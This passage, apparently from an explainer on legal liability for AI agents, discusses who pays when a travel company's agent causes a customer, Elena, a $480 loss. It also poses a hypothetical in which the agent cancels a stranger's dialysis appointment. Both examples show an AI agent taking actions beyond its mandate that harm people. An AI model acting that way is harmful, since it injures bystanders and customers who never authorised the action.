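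Liability depends on the kind of harm as much as on anyone's conduct. If the agent had cancelled a stranger's dialysis appointment and the patient had become seriously ill, the rule against purely financial claims would not apply. In the EU, the patient could also claim under the new directive if the agent was defective and recent enough to be covered.

Elena is unlikely to hire a lawyer over $480 to find out which of four parties is liable. The travel company has the logs, chose the agent's tools and earns money from every booking, so it should pay her promptly and then work out with the others who bears the cost.
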